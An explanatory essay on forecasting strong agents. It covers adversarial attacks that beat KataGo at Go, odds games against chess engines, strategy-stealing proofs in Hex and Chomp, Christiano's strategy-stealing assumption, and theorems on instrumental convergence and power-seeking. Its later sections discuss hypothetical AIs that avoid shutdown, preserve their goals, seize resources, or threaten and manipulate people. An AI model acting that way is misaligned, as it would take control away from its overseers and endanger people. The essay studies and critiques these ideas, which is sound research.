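This attacker builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a closed ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move. With ten million visits per move, which would take over an hour on good home hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

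The attacker played badly against people. A Go novice on the research team beat it, and when the researchers put it on a public server, it had a beginner's rank after more than 2,300 games. These results cannot all fit on one rating scale, because winning 97.3% of games against KataGo implies a rating about 620 points above KataGo's, and the novice would have to be rated higher still.

Another member of the team, the Go expert Kellin Pelrine, studied the attacker's games and then used the method himself without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on the same server. He also beat it after giving it nine free stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

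The attacker partly simulated KataGo by running the program's network to see what moves KataGo would make. Copying those moves would have won the attacker about half its games, so it had to exploit a weakness to do better. Pelrine could not run the network during his games and could not have predicted most of KataGo's moves. He could still forecast the result because he knew that KataGo would probably fail to notice when a ring of its stones was in danger.

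### What a rating averages over

Suppose that KataGo meets opponents of type $o$ with frequency $q(o)$, and that its expected score against them is $s(o)$. Its average score is then

$$S = \sum_o q(o)\,s(o).$$

If nobody has ever tried the ring attack, its frequency is zero, and KataGo's score of about 0.03 against it has no effect on the average score $S$. Even if one opponent in 10,000 used it, $S$ would fall by less than 0.0001. A program can therefore have a very high average score and still be almost certain to lose to a particular opponent. Elo's formula relies on the assumption that results against familiar opponents carry over to new ones.

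$S$ is a good forecast for an opponent drawn from the same mix as before. If somebody has chosen or trained the opponent to beat KataGo, the better forecast is the lowest $s(o)$ that person can find. KataGo's training site bases its ratings on about two million games between KataGo networks and warns that this may mildly inflate them.

Wang and colleagues knew before they started that KataGo must have weak spots, because perfect play in Go is out of reach. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) also distinguishes superhuman play from perfect play in its study of Connect Four and Chomp, two games in which an exact solver can identify the best moves. Superhuman play means beating people or other strong opponents, while perfect play means choosing a best move in every legal position, so a program can have a high win rate without playing perfectly. KataGo's weakness was surprising because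 it took so little effort to find and was so easy for people to see. In the positions that exposed it, KataGo was not instrumentally efficient even relative to an amateur.

Testing an agent against a few hostile opponents is not enough either. In an experiment outside Go, *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six agents, each with a different defence, against 432 trained attackers. The strongest 5% of attackers against one agent overlapped little with the strongest 5% against another. An agent may therefore withstand the attackers that defeated other agents and still lose to one tuned to it.

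### Giving the weaker player a head start

A weaker opponent can also win with ordinary play if it starts ahead. In chess, the stronger player sometimes gives odds, starting without one of their pieces to make the game more even. Volunteers have adapted Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess engines, to give odds, and the grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs the resulting programs on his home computers.

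Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes the most careful test, held in Jerusalem in November 2025. The players had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, with prize money for wins and draws, while the engine moved at blitz speed and played up to a dozen games at once. Three other results come from blitz, where each side has only a few minutes. One is from the same article, one from Kaufman's *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025), and one from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

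| Engine starts without | Pace | Opponents | Engine's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Blitz | Hikaru Nakamura, a leading grandmaster | 13 wins, 2 draws, 1 loss |
| Rook | Blitz | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Rook | Slow | Players with an average rating of 2,166 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| Queen (opponent lacks a knight) | Blitz | Jeffery Xiong, a top grandmaster | Lost 14–20 |

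In an even game, an engine rated 1,400 points above its opponents would score about 0.9997. Playing without a rook in Jerusalem, it scored 0.71. Kaufman estimates that in a slow match the engine would be evenly matched with a player rated about 2,400 at rook odds and about 2,600 at knight odds. If so, the strongest grandmasters should beat it at knight odds in slow games, though Nakamura lost heavily to it in blitz. Kaufman's comparison puts the value of the extra time to people at about 600 rating points at rook odds. Thirty-one games are too few to estimate these numbers precisely, but they are better evidence than the far larger number of casual games. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of online games, says its own statistics are probably biased in the engine's favour.

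Giving up the queen is a much bigger handicap, but most strong players still could not outscore the engine in blitz. International masters and grandmasters played it more than 400 times for a small prize, with three minutes each plus one second a move, and only Xiong won more games than he lost.

The engine does this partly by playing objectively poor moves. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains that at odds, keeping up the tension matters much more than finding the best move, and that the engine often has to make its position even worse to get winning chances. This works because people make mistakes in complicated positions, whereas another top engine would win if given an extra rook. How large a handicap a stronger player can overcome therefore depends on the opponent.

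In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 with two extra stones in each game. A Chinese news report, 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), puts his lead at the start of the last game at 18.5 points and his chance of winning at 99%. He had five hours, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move. Yet most people in the Go world had expected him to lose the match, and he lost the first game badly. The 99% presumably came from a Go program. Programs like KataGo learn to estimate winning chances by playing against themselves, so the figure was a forecast for a player of the program's strength with two extra stones, and was weak evidence of Shin's own chances.

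Shin planned to avoid fights and protect his lead. A newspaper account of the second game, 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), gives a reason people play this way against AI. When the program starts a fight or leaves a group of stones undefended, a human opponent is almost certain that it has an answer ready. Kasparov made a similar assumption about Deep Blue when he resigned a game he could perhaps have drawn. This assumption is usually sensible with KataGo, but Pelrine won because he did not make it.

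### When skill does not decide the game

The stronger side can also lose through bad luck. In Fog of War chess, players see only part of the board, so a sound strategy has to include some unpredictable gambles. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) presents Obscuro, a superhuman program for this game. As Black, Obscuro sometimes plays an opening that loses to one particular sequence of White moves, so anybody who memorizes the sequence will beat it some of the time. The gamble is worth taking against a strong opponent, but Obscuro does not model its opponent, so it also takes the risk against weak ones, when it doesn't need to. Over many games, it would still win far more often than it lost.

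At the other extreme, two people who have both mastered noughts and crosses will always draw.

Predicting that the stronger player will win is therefore safe only under three conditions. The opponent must resemble those the stronger player earned its reputation against. The two sides must have comparable resources, such as material and time, or a skill gap large enough to make up the difference. And the game must be one that skill decides. Each upset below violates at least one of these conditions.

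| Upset | Typical opponent | Comparable resources | Skill decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained attacker beats KataGo | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pelrine beats a KataGo program with nine extra stones | No | No, but they favoured the program | Yes |
| Shin beats KataGo with two extra stones | Yes | No | Yes |
| Xiong beats Leela with a queen against a knight | Yes | No | Yes |
| A weak player beats Obscuro | Yes | Yes | Not in a single game |

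The attacker's million practice games were a resource that KataGo lacked. They mattered because they made the attacker unlike any opponent KataGo had met. During the games themselves, though, KataGo searched more than the attacker did.

### Whether a stronger agent would repair itself

A more capable agent might find and fix its own weaknesses, and then the first condition would matter less as agents improved. Self-play already does some of this, since a program that keeps losing to an easy trick will learn to avoid it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested how far such repair can go by training new attackers against each of three defences.

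KataGo's developer, David Wu, introduced the first defence in December 2022, when he began starting a small share of KataGo's practice games from positions with a ring attack under way. The original attacker soon won almost no games, but retrained attackers found new versions of the ring that worked. One attacker found a different method, which the researchers call the gift attack. KataGo gives up two stones, expecting to recapture, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. KataGo had apparently learned to ignore this rule. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the experiments, points out that the rule almost never matters in normal games, where the same shape is usually harmless.

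For the second defence, the researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. With a modest amount of search, each new KataGo nearly always beat the attacker it had trained against, but the last attacker still won 42% of its games against the final KataGo at 65,536 visits. The training also left KataGo weaker than the original, which won 66% of its games against the final version.

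The third defence changed the type of network. KataGo's network processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, which might explain why it misjudges large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached roughly the level of top professionals but was also vulnerable to attacks that used rings. *ResTNet* (2024) combined the two designs and substantially reduced the original attack's success rate, which had been 70%, but Tseng and colleagues note that the combined network remained vulnerable.

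| Defended program | Visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised on ring positions, December 2023 (gift attack) | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Practised on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds, last attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds, newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

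The last row shows that the neighbourhood design was not the cause, but it does not show that beating the new program took little compute, since the attacker had far more training than its target. More search helped KataGo in some cases. The newly trained attacker in the fourth row won only 4% of its games once KataGo had 4,096 visits. But when Wang and colleagues gave the undefended KataGo a billion visits in each of five positions where it had gone wrong, it still chose a losing move every time.

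These results give some support to the idea of self-repair. Fixing any one attack took little computation once somebody had found it. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defences. Tseng and colleagues think that practice against a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program completely, and they suggest looking for faster ways to generate attacks.

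KataGo played tens of millions of games against itself without discovering the ring, because an opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it. People had to supply each attack, and KataGo then learned to handle that version without generalizing to others. An amateur who understands one ring can defend against practically all of them. A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* had earlier distinguished two possibilities: either KataGo had one or two bugs that training would remove, or there would always be another exploit, however many were fixed. Nine rounds of repair make the first possibility look less likely, though they cannot prove the second.

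A frozen program is also a poor test of what a more capable agent could do about its own flaws. A person who lost ten games to the same trick would stop and work out what was going wrong, but the KataGo in these experiments did not learn from its losses. As defences, Tseng and colleagues propose updating the program while it is under attack and training it against a varied population of opponents instead of copies of itself. The latest KataGo network they attacked dates from May 2024. The project has since released considerably stronger networks, and the old win rates don't reliably predict how those would fare either.

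## Proving who wins at Hex without finding the winning moves

KataGo's rating summarized its past games, so it could not guarantee a result against a new kind of opponent. In some games, a mathematical proof can provide that guarantee. The best-known example is Hex, where a short argument shows that the first player can beat every possible opponent. The argument lets us predict the outcome without predicting any moves, since it does not identify a winning one. On boards of the usual size, nobody has proved that any particular opening wins.

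The Danish poet and mathematician Piet Hein invented Hex in 1942, and John Nash rediscovered it a few years later as a student at Princeton. The board is a rhombus of hexagonal cells, usually 11 by 11. Blue owns two opposite sides and Red owns the other two. The players take turns placing a stone of their own colour on any empty cell, and stones never move or leave the board. A player wins by joining their two sides with an unbroken chain of their stones.

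### Nash's strategy-stealing proof

The proof starts from the fact that Hex has no draws. On a full board, if the red stones connected to one of Red's sides reach Red's other side, Red has a winning chain. If they don't, the blue stones along their border form a chain between Blue's sides. The players cannot both have a chain, because the two chains would have to cross.

Hex is finite, has no draws, and involves no chance or hidden information, so one player must have a winning strategy, meaning a rule that picks a move in every position and wins whatever the opponent does. If Blue, who moves first, has no winning strategy, Red can answer any move by Blue with a reply that still leaves Blue without one. If Red always picks such a reply, Blue never wins, so Red does.

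Now suppose Red has a winning strategy. Blue puts a first stone anywhere, ignores it, and from then on plays as if Red had moved first, following Red's strategy with the colours and sides exchanged. The board is symmetrical, so the strategy works just as well for Blue. If it calls for the cell that holds the ignored stone, Blue counts that stone as the move, puts a new stone on any empty cell, and ignores the new one instead. *A Brief Review of Fixed Points, Hex Game and Hex Theorem* (2025) includes a lemma that extra pieces of one's own colour cannot hurt, so Blue wins. But Red's strategy was supposed to beat everything Blue could do, and both players cannot win. So Red has no winning strategy, and Blue must have one.

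Red's winning strategy, which Blue steals in the proof, does not exist, so Blue has nothing to copy in a real game. Somebody who predicts an opponent from their own best plan has to find that plan, whereas Nash's argument uses only the assumption that the plan would win. Casco, Pacifico and Sanhueza (2026), in *Optimal Play in Hex on Finite and Infinite Boards*, call the theorem "as elegant as it is unsatisfying".

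### How hard it is to find the moves

On a small enough board, the winning moves are easy to find. On a 3-by-3 board, for example, Blue can win by opening in the centre. The centre stone then touches two empty cells along each of Blue's sides. If Red takes one cell of a pair, Blue takes the other, so Red cannot stop Blue from connecting the centre stone to both sides.

Larger boards are much harder to solve. In 2010, the solver built by the Computer Hex research group at the University of Alberta needed ten minutes to determine the winner for every opening on the 7-by-7 board and 30 hours on the 8-by-8 board. On the 9-by-9 board, a single opening could take a month. The group finished the 9-by-9 openings in 2012 and showed in 2013 that the centre opening wins on the 10-by-10 board. *New Hex Patterns for Fill and Prune* (Fabiano and Hayward, 2020) reports four known winning openings on the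 10-by-10 board, and *Expected Work Search* (2024) still lists it as the largest solved board. The standard 11-by-11 board has roughly $2.4 \times 10^{56}$ positions, compared with about $10^{22}$ for the 7-by-7 board.

Solvers get this far only because they also reason about patterns, such as the pairs of cells in the 3-by-3 example. The program in *Expected Work Search* explored more than 93 million nodes, or points in its search, to solve the 6-by-6 board without using patterns, but only 26 nodes when it was given some basic ones.

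Stefan Reisch proved in 1981 that deciding who wins from an arbitrary Hex position is PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for PSPACE-complete problems. The result does not prove that the empty board is hard to win from, since a good player might win from it without reaching any of the difficult positions.

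Bodwin and Grossman (2019), in *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive*, asked whether finding a winning move is generally still hard after a strategy-stealing proof has shown that the first player can win. Their first example is artificial. It starts with any game that has no draws and whose winner is hard to work out, and adds an opening move in which the first player chooses which side to play. The first player can win this new game because one of the two sides must be the winning one, but she has to work out who wins the original game to know which side to choose. They then prove that finding a winning move is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE, in two more natural families of games, one that includes Hex and one that includes Chomp. Finding a winning move in Hex or Chomp could still be easy, because a hard family can have easy members.

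### Checking the argument on a chocolate bar

Chomp, which the mathematician David Gale introduced in 1974, is simple enough to check by hand. The board is a rectangular chocolate bar with a poisoned square at the top left. A player picks a square and eats it, along with every remaining square that is neither above it nor to its left. Whoever eats the poisoned square loses.

In Chomp, the first player can win on any bar with more than one square. If the first player opens by eating only the bottom-right corner, either that move wins or the second player has a winning reply. Any such reply would also have eaten the corner if it had still been there, so the first player could have opened with the reply instead and left exactly the same squares. One of the two openings therefore wins.

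On a bar with two rows and three columns, the corner bite wins. The second player has four replies that avoid the poison:

| Second player bites | Squares left | First player's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Top middle | The left column | Bottom left, leaving only the poison |
| Top right | A two-by-two square | Bottom middle, leaving an L of three squares |
| Bottom left | The top row | Top middle, leaving only the poison |
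| Bottom middle | The top row and the bottom-left square | Top right, leaving an L of three squares |

From the L, the second player has to take one arm or the poison. If they take an arm, the first player takes the other, leaving only the poison.

On a three-by-three bar, the corner bite loses. The second player replies by biting the centre square, which leaves the top row and the left column as two equal arms of an L. Whenever the first player shortens one arm, the second player shortens the other to match, until the first player has to eat the poison. The first player can steal this reply by biting the centre square at the start. Biting the square diagonally next to the poison also wins on every larger square bar.

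In Chomp, the existence proof also rules out some opening moves. An opening that leaves a smaller rectangle of more than one square loses, because the opponent then moves first on that rectangle and can win. On the two-by-three bar, this rules out three of the six squares, and a fourth is the poison.

Mathematicians have also proved how many winning openings some Chomp bars have, or where those openings cannot be, without finding them. *Structural Results for 4 x n Chomp* (2026) describes one-row, two-row and square bars as the easy cases and three-row bars as much harder. Sheiner (2026), in *Unique Winning Opening Move in Three-Row Chomp*, proved that every three-row bar has exactly one winning opening, but finding it still requires building up a table of losing positions. Padhi (2026), in *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics*, worked with Anthropic's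 model Claude and proved that no bar has two winning openings in the same row or column. A computer search then found a 10-by-42 bar with exactly three winning openings.

### Why the proof fails in chess and Go

Nash's proof has four premises:

- The game is finite, with no chance or hidden information.
- It cannot end in a draw.
- The two players have the same means of winning, apart from who moves first.
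- An extra move never hurts.

Chomp violates the last premise, since a wrong bite can lose the game. Its proof relies instead on the fact that any later bite, if made as the first move, would also have removed the corner. If a game allows draws but meets the other premises, as noughts and crosses does, the argument still shows that the second player cannot force a win. On a Hex board with unequal sides, the third premise fails, and the player with the shorter distance to cross can win even when moving second.

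This argument fails in chess because having to move can hurt a player, which is called zugzwang. In an ending that Philidor published in 1777, for example, Black is in trouble because it is Black's turn and the rook has to move away from the king. White therefore cannot assume that an arbitrary first move does no harm and then take over Black's supposed strategy. Even if the argument worked, it would prove only that Black cannot force a win, because chess has draws.

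In chess, White scores between 52% and 56%, so most players believe moving first is an advantage, but those results don't prove it. Claude Shannon pointed out that the argument used for Hex would work in chess if players could pass. White would play a winning first move if there was one and pass otherwise. After a pass, Black would face the same position with the colours exchanged and would have no winning move either, so White could always get at least a draw.

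Go allows passing. On an empty board with no compensation, Black, who moves first, could pass and take over any winning strategy White had. Since the 1930s, however, White has usually received extra points for moving second. If Black passes, Black becomes the second player but doesn't get those points, so a strategy that wins narrowly for White might lose for Black. The compensation usually includes half a point to prevent draws, so one side should still have a winning strategy, but the proof no longer shows which.

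The International Computer Games Association's page *Hex Information* explains that Hex players often compensate the second player with a swap rule, which lets that player change sides after seeing the first stone. With this rule, the second player can always win by taking over a winning opening and leaving a losing one alone, but has to know which openings win.

### Perfect players and merely strong ones

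All of these results concern perfect play. A winning strategy exists for a beginner who moves first on an 11-by-11 Hex board, but the beginner will almost certainly lose to a strong program. Forecasting that game requires evidence about the players and the conditions of play, as with KataGo.

Bodwin and Grossman describe a game in which perfect and limited players would get opposite results. Player 1 announces a test that each number either passes or fails. Player 2 wins by naming a number that passes. If player 2 fails, player 1 can win by naming one, and if neither succeeds, player 2 wins. With unlimited computing power, player 2 always wins, because either some number passes and player 2 finds it, or no number passes. With limited computing power, player 1 can choose a secret number and scramble it with a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. A number passes if the function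 gives the same result for it as for the secret number. If such functions exist, as cryptographers assume, player 2 will almost certainly fail to name a number that passes, and player 1 then wins by naming the secret one.

In Hex, players of limited skill should still prefer to move first, because an extra stone never worsens a player's position. The advantage of moving first is less clear in Chomp, since a player who cannot find the winning opening may make a first move that gives the opponent a winning position.

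### Copying an unaligned AI's strategy

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano applies a similar idea to competition between people and AI. He imagines that humans control 99% of the world's resources and that an unaligned AI, whose goals conflict with theirs, controls 1%. He divides the humans into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI does, then by symmetry each of the 100 parties, including the AI, can expect only 1% of the influence over the long-run future. This argument, which Christiano credits to Jessica Taylor, doesn't require anyone to predict what the AI would do.

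The assumption in the title is that whatever strategy an unaligned AI could use to shape the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources could use an analogous one to gain a similar amount of flexible influence. Flexible influence is influence they can decide how to use later. The easiest case is money. An aligned AI, one that works for its users, could make the same investments as the unaligned AI and give its users the profits.

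This is weaker than Nash's proof. The humans have to carry out their stolen strategy, which Blue never has to do, and nobody has shown that the humans' position is symmetrical with the AI's. Christiano offers the assumption only as a plausible default and lists eleven ways it could fail.

He thinks the most important one is that alignment may be too hard. If every highly capable AI wanted to fill the universe with paperclips, building one would be a useful strategy only for someone who wanted paperclips. Other powerful things that people create and cannot control could cause similar problems, such as a bureaucracy that outcompetes its rivals without serving anyone's considered goals.

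Values also change from one generation to the next. A sixteenth-century noble with precise wishes for the distant future had no good way to make later generations carry them out. Christiano regards this as the clearest failure of strategy-stealing in history but doesn't worry much about it, since he is inclined to let later generations decide for themselves.

Three of the failures come from human weaknesses. People have to stay alive while they work out what they want, so an AI that cares only about paperclips could threaten them with a plague, and they could not make the same threat in return. The AI would have weak points too, such as the infrastructure it runs on. An enemy could also manipulate people rather than kill them. If an aligned AI does whatever its user wants, changing what the user wants is enough to redirect the AI. Finally, some goals may be easier to persuade people of than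 others, which would favour whoever holds them.

The next three concern conflict and cooperation. In bargaining, a party with 1% of the resources might threaten to destroy everything unless it gets half. The majority cannot make the same threat because it has far more to lose. An agent that doesn't mind whether the world survives can also take profitable risks that a more careful agent has to avoid. Agents with simple, explicit goals may also find it easier to compromise and act together, while humans have to negotiate over how to govern whatever they share.

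The most speculative item is that an agent might gain influence through simulations of civilizations like ours, and it is unclear whether humans could copy that strategy. The last item is that people care about things besides the long-run future. If the AI spends all of its 1% on gaining influence and humans spend only a tenth of their 99%, the AI accounts for 1 part in 10.9 of the total spending, or about 9%.

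Christiano answers this last problem by counting only the part of people's preferences that concerns the long term. The AI would then gain a one-time advantage, but the rest of the argument would still hold. A commenter objected that people might come to wish they had cared more about the long term, in which case a one-time advantage could still lose them much of the universe's value. Christiano responded that he was particularly concerned that people would hand resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time, and that this failure probably belonged on his list too.

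Another objection in the same discussion was that an aligned AI may have to respect its user's mistakes, including a failure to understand a complicated strategy. Christiano replied that he meant broad instructions, such as to acquire influence that the user can later use as they like. In a follow-up, a commenter distinguished understanding the reasons for a plan from being able to judge it, perhaps with help from other AI systems. An AI limited to plans its user understands could not copy a superhuman strategy. The assumption therefore depends on people being able to approve plans they could not have devised, which is the situation Vinge's principle describes.

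Some writers use the term to mean that a single AI system is equally good at pursuing all the things people might want from it. A system that was much better at raising profits than at helping people reflect on their values would lack this property, even if it had no goals of its own. *Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety* (2021) is an attempt to separate the term's uses.

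*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* starts from the observation that humanity now has all the power and, if it doesn't want to give that power up, can lose it only by making a mistake. This treats humanity as a single player, although people compete with one another and some may gain by helping an AI. Even for a single player, this doesn't make losing unlikely. The first player at Hex can also lose only by making a mistake, but a beginner playing first on a large board against a strong program will almost certainly make one.

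## Predicting an optimal agent whose goal is unknown

Forecasts about chess engines and Hex players rely on knowing that the player wants to win, but some forecasts require less knowledge of the agent's goal. In Arbital's example of the alien machine, engineers can recognise the pipes and cables as good engineering without knowing what the machine is for. We may therefore be more certain of an agent's means than of its goals.

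Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 turned this idea into a prediction about advanced AI, now known as the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that agents with very different final goals, those pursued for their own sake, will tend to pursue the same few means. Bostrom's list includes staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, thinking better, developing technology and acquiring resources, and later writers added power. For example, a machine whose goal is to make paperclips and one whose goal is to compute digits of π would both achieve more if nobody switched them off. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis adds that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any final goal. From the two theses he concludes that a superintelligent machine would by default be a catastrophe, since even the machine computing digits of π could have reason to seize resources and remove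 people who might interfere.

Bostrom's statement of the thesis conflates two claims: that certain means would help most agents, and that most agents will therefore pursue them. Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire would help him, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Thorstad (2026) writes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that he has many uses for money but would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He adds that an argument for catastrophe needs a third, much stronger claim, that agents will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

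Even the first claim needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin examines two accounts, one based on probability and one on fit, and argues that neither supports the dangerous version of the thesis.

### One end state against two

The second claim, about what agents will do, is easier to examine in a small decision problem. An agent can go left, which leads to end state A, or right, which leads to a junction where it chooses between end states B and C. It cares only about which end state it reaches. An observer who knows nothing about the agent's goal treats the rewards of A, B and C as independent draws from the same continuous distribution, so ties have probability zero.

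Each end state is then the best of the three with probability 1/3. The agent goes right if B or C is best, so it goes right with probability 2/3. With nine end states on the right, the figure is 9/10, and with $n$ it is

$$\frac{n}{n+1}.$$

The shape of the distribution makes no difference. Here the observer can predict the first move with 90% confidence but has only a 10% chance of predicting the end state, whereas in chess Ann could predict the result but not the moves.

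The bias towards the right depends on the agent being able to choose between B and C at the junction. If a coin toss determines which one it reaches, going right is worth the average of the two rewards. When the reward distribution is symmetric, this average is as likely to fall below A's reward as above it, so the agent goes right with probability 1/2. Gallow proves a general version of this for a single choice between two acts with different expected consequences. If the agent's desires for each possible world are independent and symmetric around a common average, the agent is equally likely to prefer either act.

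### The power-seeking theorems

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, extended the left-or-right argument to a large class of environments. They used Markov decision processes, a standard model in reinforcement learning, where AI systems learn from rewards. Each process has a finite set of states, actions that move the agent between them, and a reward for each state. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by a discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy earns more discounted reward.

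Turner and colleagues define the power of a state $s$ as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

$V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most reward the agent can get from $s$ onwards if its reward function is $R$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the reward functions it might have. The definition subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent cannot change the reward for its current state, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, end state A has power 1/2, the average of one draw, and the junction has power 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

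Their main results do not require any particular distribution of rewards. There are six ways to assign the rewards 3, 2 and 1 to A, B and C. Going left is best in the two where A gets the 3, and going right is best in the other four. When Turner and colleagues say that one option is optimal for "most" reward functions, they mean that it is optimal in at least as many of these assignments as the alternative, whichever numbers one starts with.

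The result requires a symmetry in the environment, in which the options on the right contain a copy of the options on the left. In the example, exchanging the labels A and B turns the one option on the left into one of the options on the right. Exchanging the rewards of A and B therefore turns every assignment that favours left into one that favours right. So at least as many assignments favour right as favour left, and because C is an extra option, sometimes more do.

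This argument guarantees only that at least half of the assignments favouring one side or the other favour the right. Turner and colleagues left open whether the tendency is stronger when the larger set contains many copies of the smaller one, as it does here with nine end states on the right.

The theorems apply to shutdown. If an agent maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future, for most reward functions it will avoid ending up in any one particular resting state. Being switched off is usually a single state with no exit. In Pac-Man, for example, moving into a nearby ghost leads to one "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of other possibilities open. Staying alive therefore earns more reward under most reward functions, even though most of them don't resemble the game's score. The same theorem implies that a robot will tend not to stand forever on one particular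 spot in a room, though it may still cross that spot because it can leave again.

The action that leads to more power is sometimes the wrong one for most goals, so the results are not true by definition. Turner and colleagues give an environment in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, yet the second action is optimal with probability 2/3. The more powerful state gives access to everything the other does and more, but for most goals going there is a detour.

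They also conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents that care enough about the future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They say their results do not show that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

### Outcomes that resemble one another

The figure of 2/3 still holds if the rewards of A, B and C are all correlated with one another to the same degree, because each is still equally likely to be the best. The figure changes when the end states on one side have similar rewards. If B and C always have the same reward, the agent goes right with probability 1/2. If the nine end states form three groups, and the members of each group always have the same reward, the probability falls from 9/10 to 3/4.

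Thorstad uses a case of this kind against the theorem about shutdown. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do outside, and by the theorem's reasoning most reward functions favour going in.

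If the conclusion is right, engineers could solve the shutdown problem by telling agents about Dreamland. The conclusion could also be wrong, presumably because a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are nearly alike and value them alike. Thorstad is sympathetic to this second answer, but points out that it gives up the state-counting method that the original conclusion depended on.

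A defender of the theorem can reply that the world outside contains outcomes that many goals would distinguish, while few goals would distinguish one sheep from another. This seems right, and it keeps some of the prediction that agents will avoid shutdown. But the theorem doesn't determine which differences between outcomes the agent is likely to care about, and judging that requires knowing something about its goal.

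### Agents that do not choose the best option

The prediction in the small problem also holds for some agents that are not optimal. An agent that always went to the worst end state would still go right with probability 2/3, since the worst is equally likely to be any of the three. The same is true of an agent that picks at random among the end states that meet some standard. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) generalize this in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They call a way of making decisions retargetable if changing a setting, such as the utility function, can redirect it towards other outcomes, and they prove that this is enough to produce power-seeking tendencies. An agent that turned left whatever its goal would not be retargetable, so the theorem does not apply to it.

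An agent's ignorance of its own options is a bigger problem for the forecast. In an example from the original paper, going left leads to a choice of two end states and going right to a choice of three. But two of the three on the right can each be reached by only one action out of $10^{10^{10}}$. An optimal agent would find those actions and, with independent rewards, go right with probability 3/5. An agent that learns by trial and error would almost certainly never find them, so it would know of two end states on the left and one on the right, and go left with probability 2/3.

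An observer who counts all the options that exist will misjudge an agent that knows of only some of them. With a more capable agent, the observer is likely to count too few options, because the agent may know of some that the observer has missed.

### What random desires favour

Gallow asks which items on Bostrom's list still hold if a superintelligent agent, whom he calls Sia, has desires drawn at random. He finds three biases. The first is towards acts that leave less to chance. If Sia's desires for different worlds are independent draws from the same normal distribution, the expected utility of a lottery averages several draws, so it varies less from one set of desires to another than the expected utility of an act whose result is certain. With three or more acts available, the one whose expected utility varies most is the most likely to be the best. In one of Gallow's illustrations, three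 acts have probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29% of being the best. He sees no reason to think that acquiring resources or technology generally leaves less to chance, and improving her own mind may leave more, since Sia cannot know what she will choose afterwards.

The second bias is towards keeping her present desires. Suppose that if Sia keeps them she can later choose between prizes $a$ and $b$, and that if she changes them she will certainly choose $a$. She may also care whether her desires changed, so there are three different outcomes. She can get the better of two of them by keeping her desires, but only the third by changing them. As in the left-or-right problem, if her utilities for the three outcomes are drawn independently from one continuous distribution, she keeps her desires with probability 2/3.

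*A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, by a group including Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it and so is not failing to take the means to a goal it has. This objection need not undermine Gallow's calculation, which concerns what Sia's desires favour while she still has them.

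The third bias is towards choices that lead to more choices. Suppose that each day Sia can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for a different one. On the first day, she compares one prize with the best of all the later ones, so she will probably wait. This bias can work against survival. In Gallow's example, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death and get the same choice again if she survives. Playing leads to more possible choices, so random desires make her more likely to play, especially if she commits herself to a whole plan at the start.

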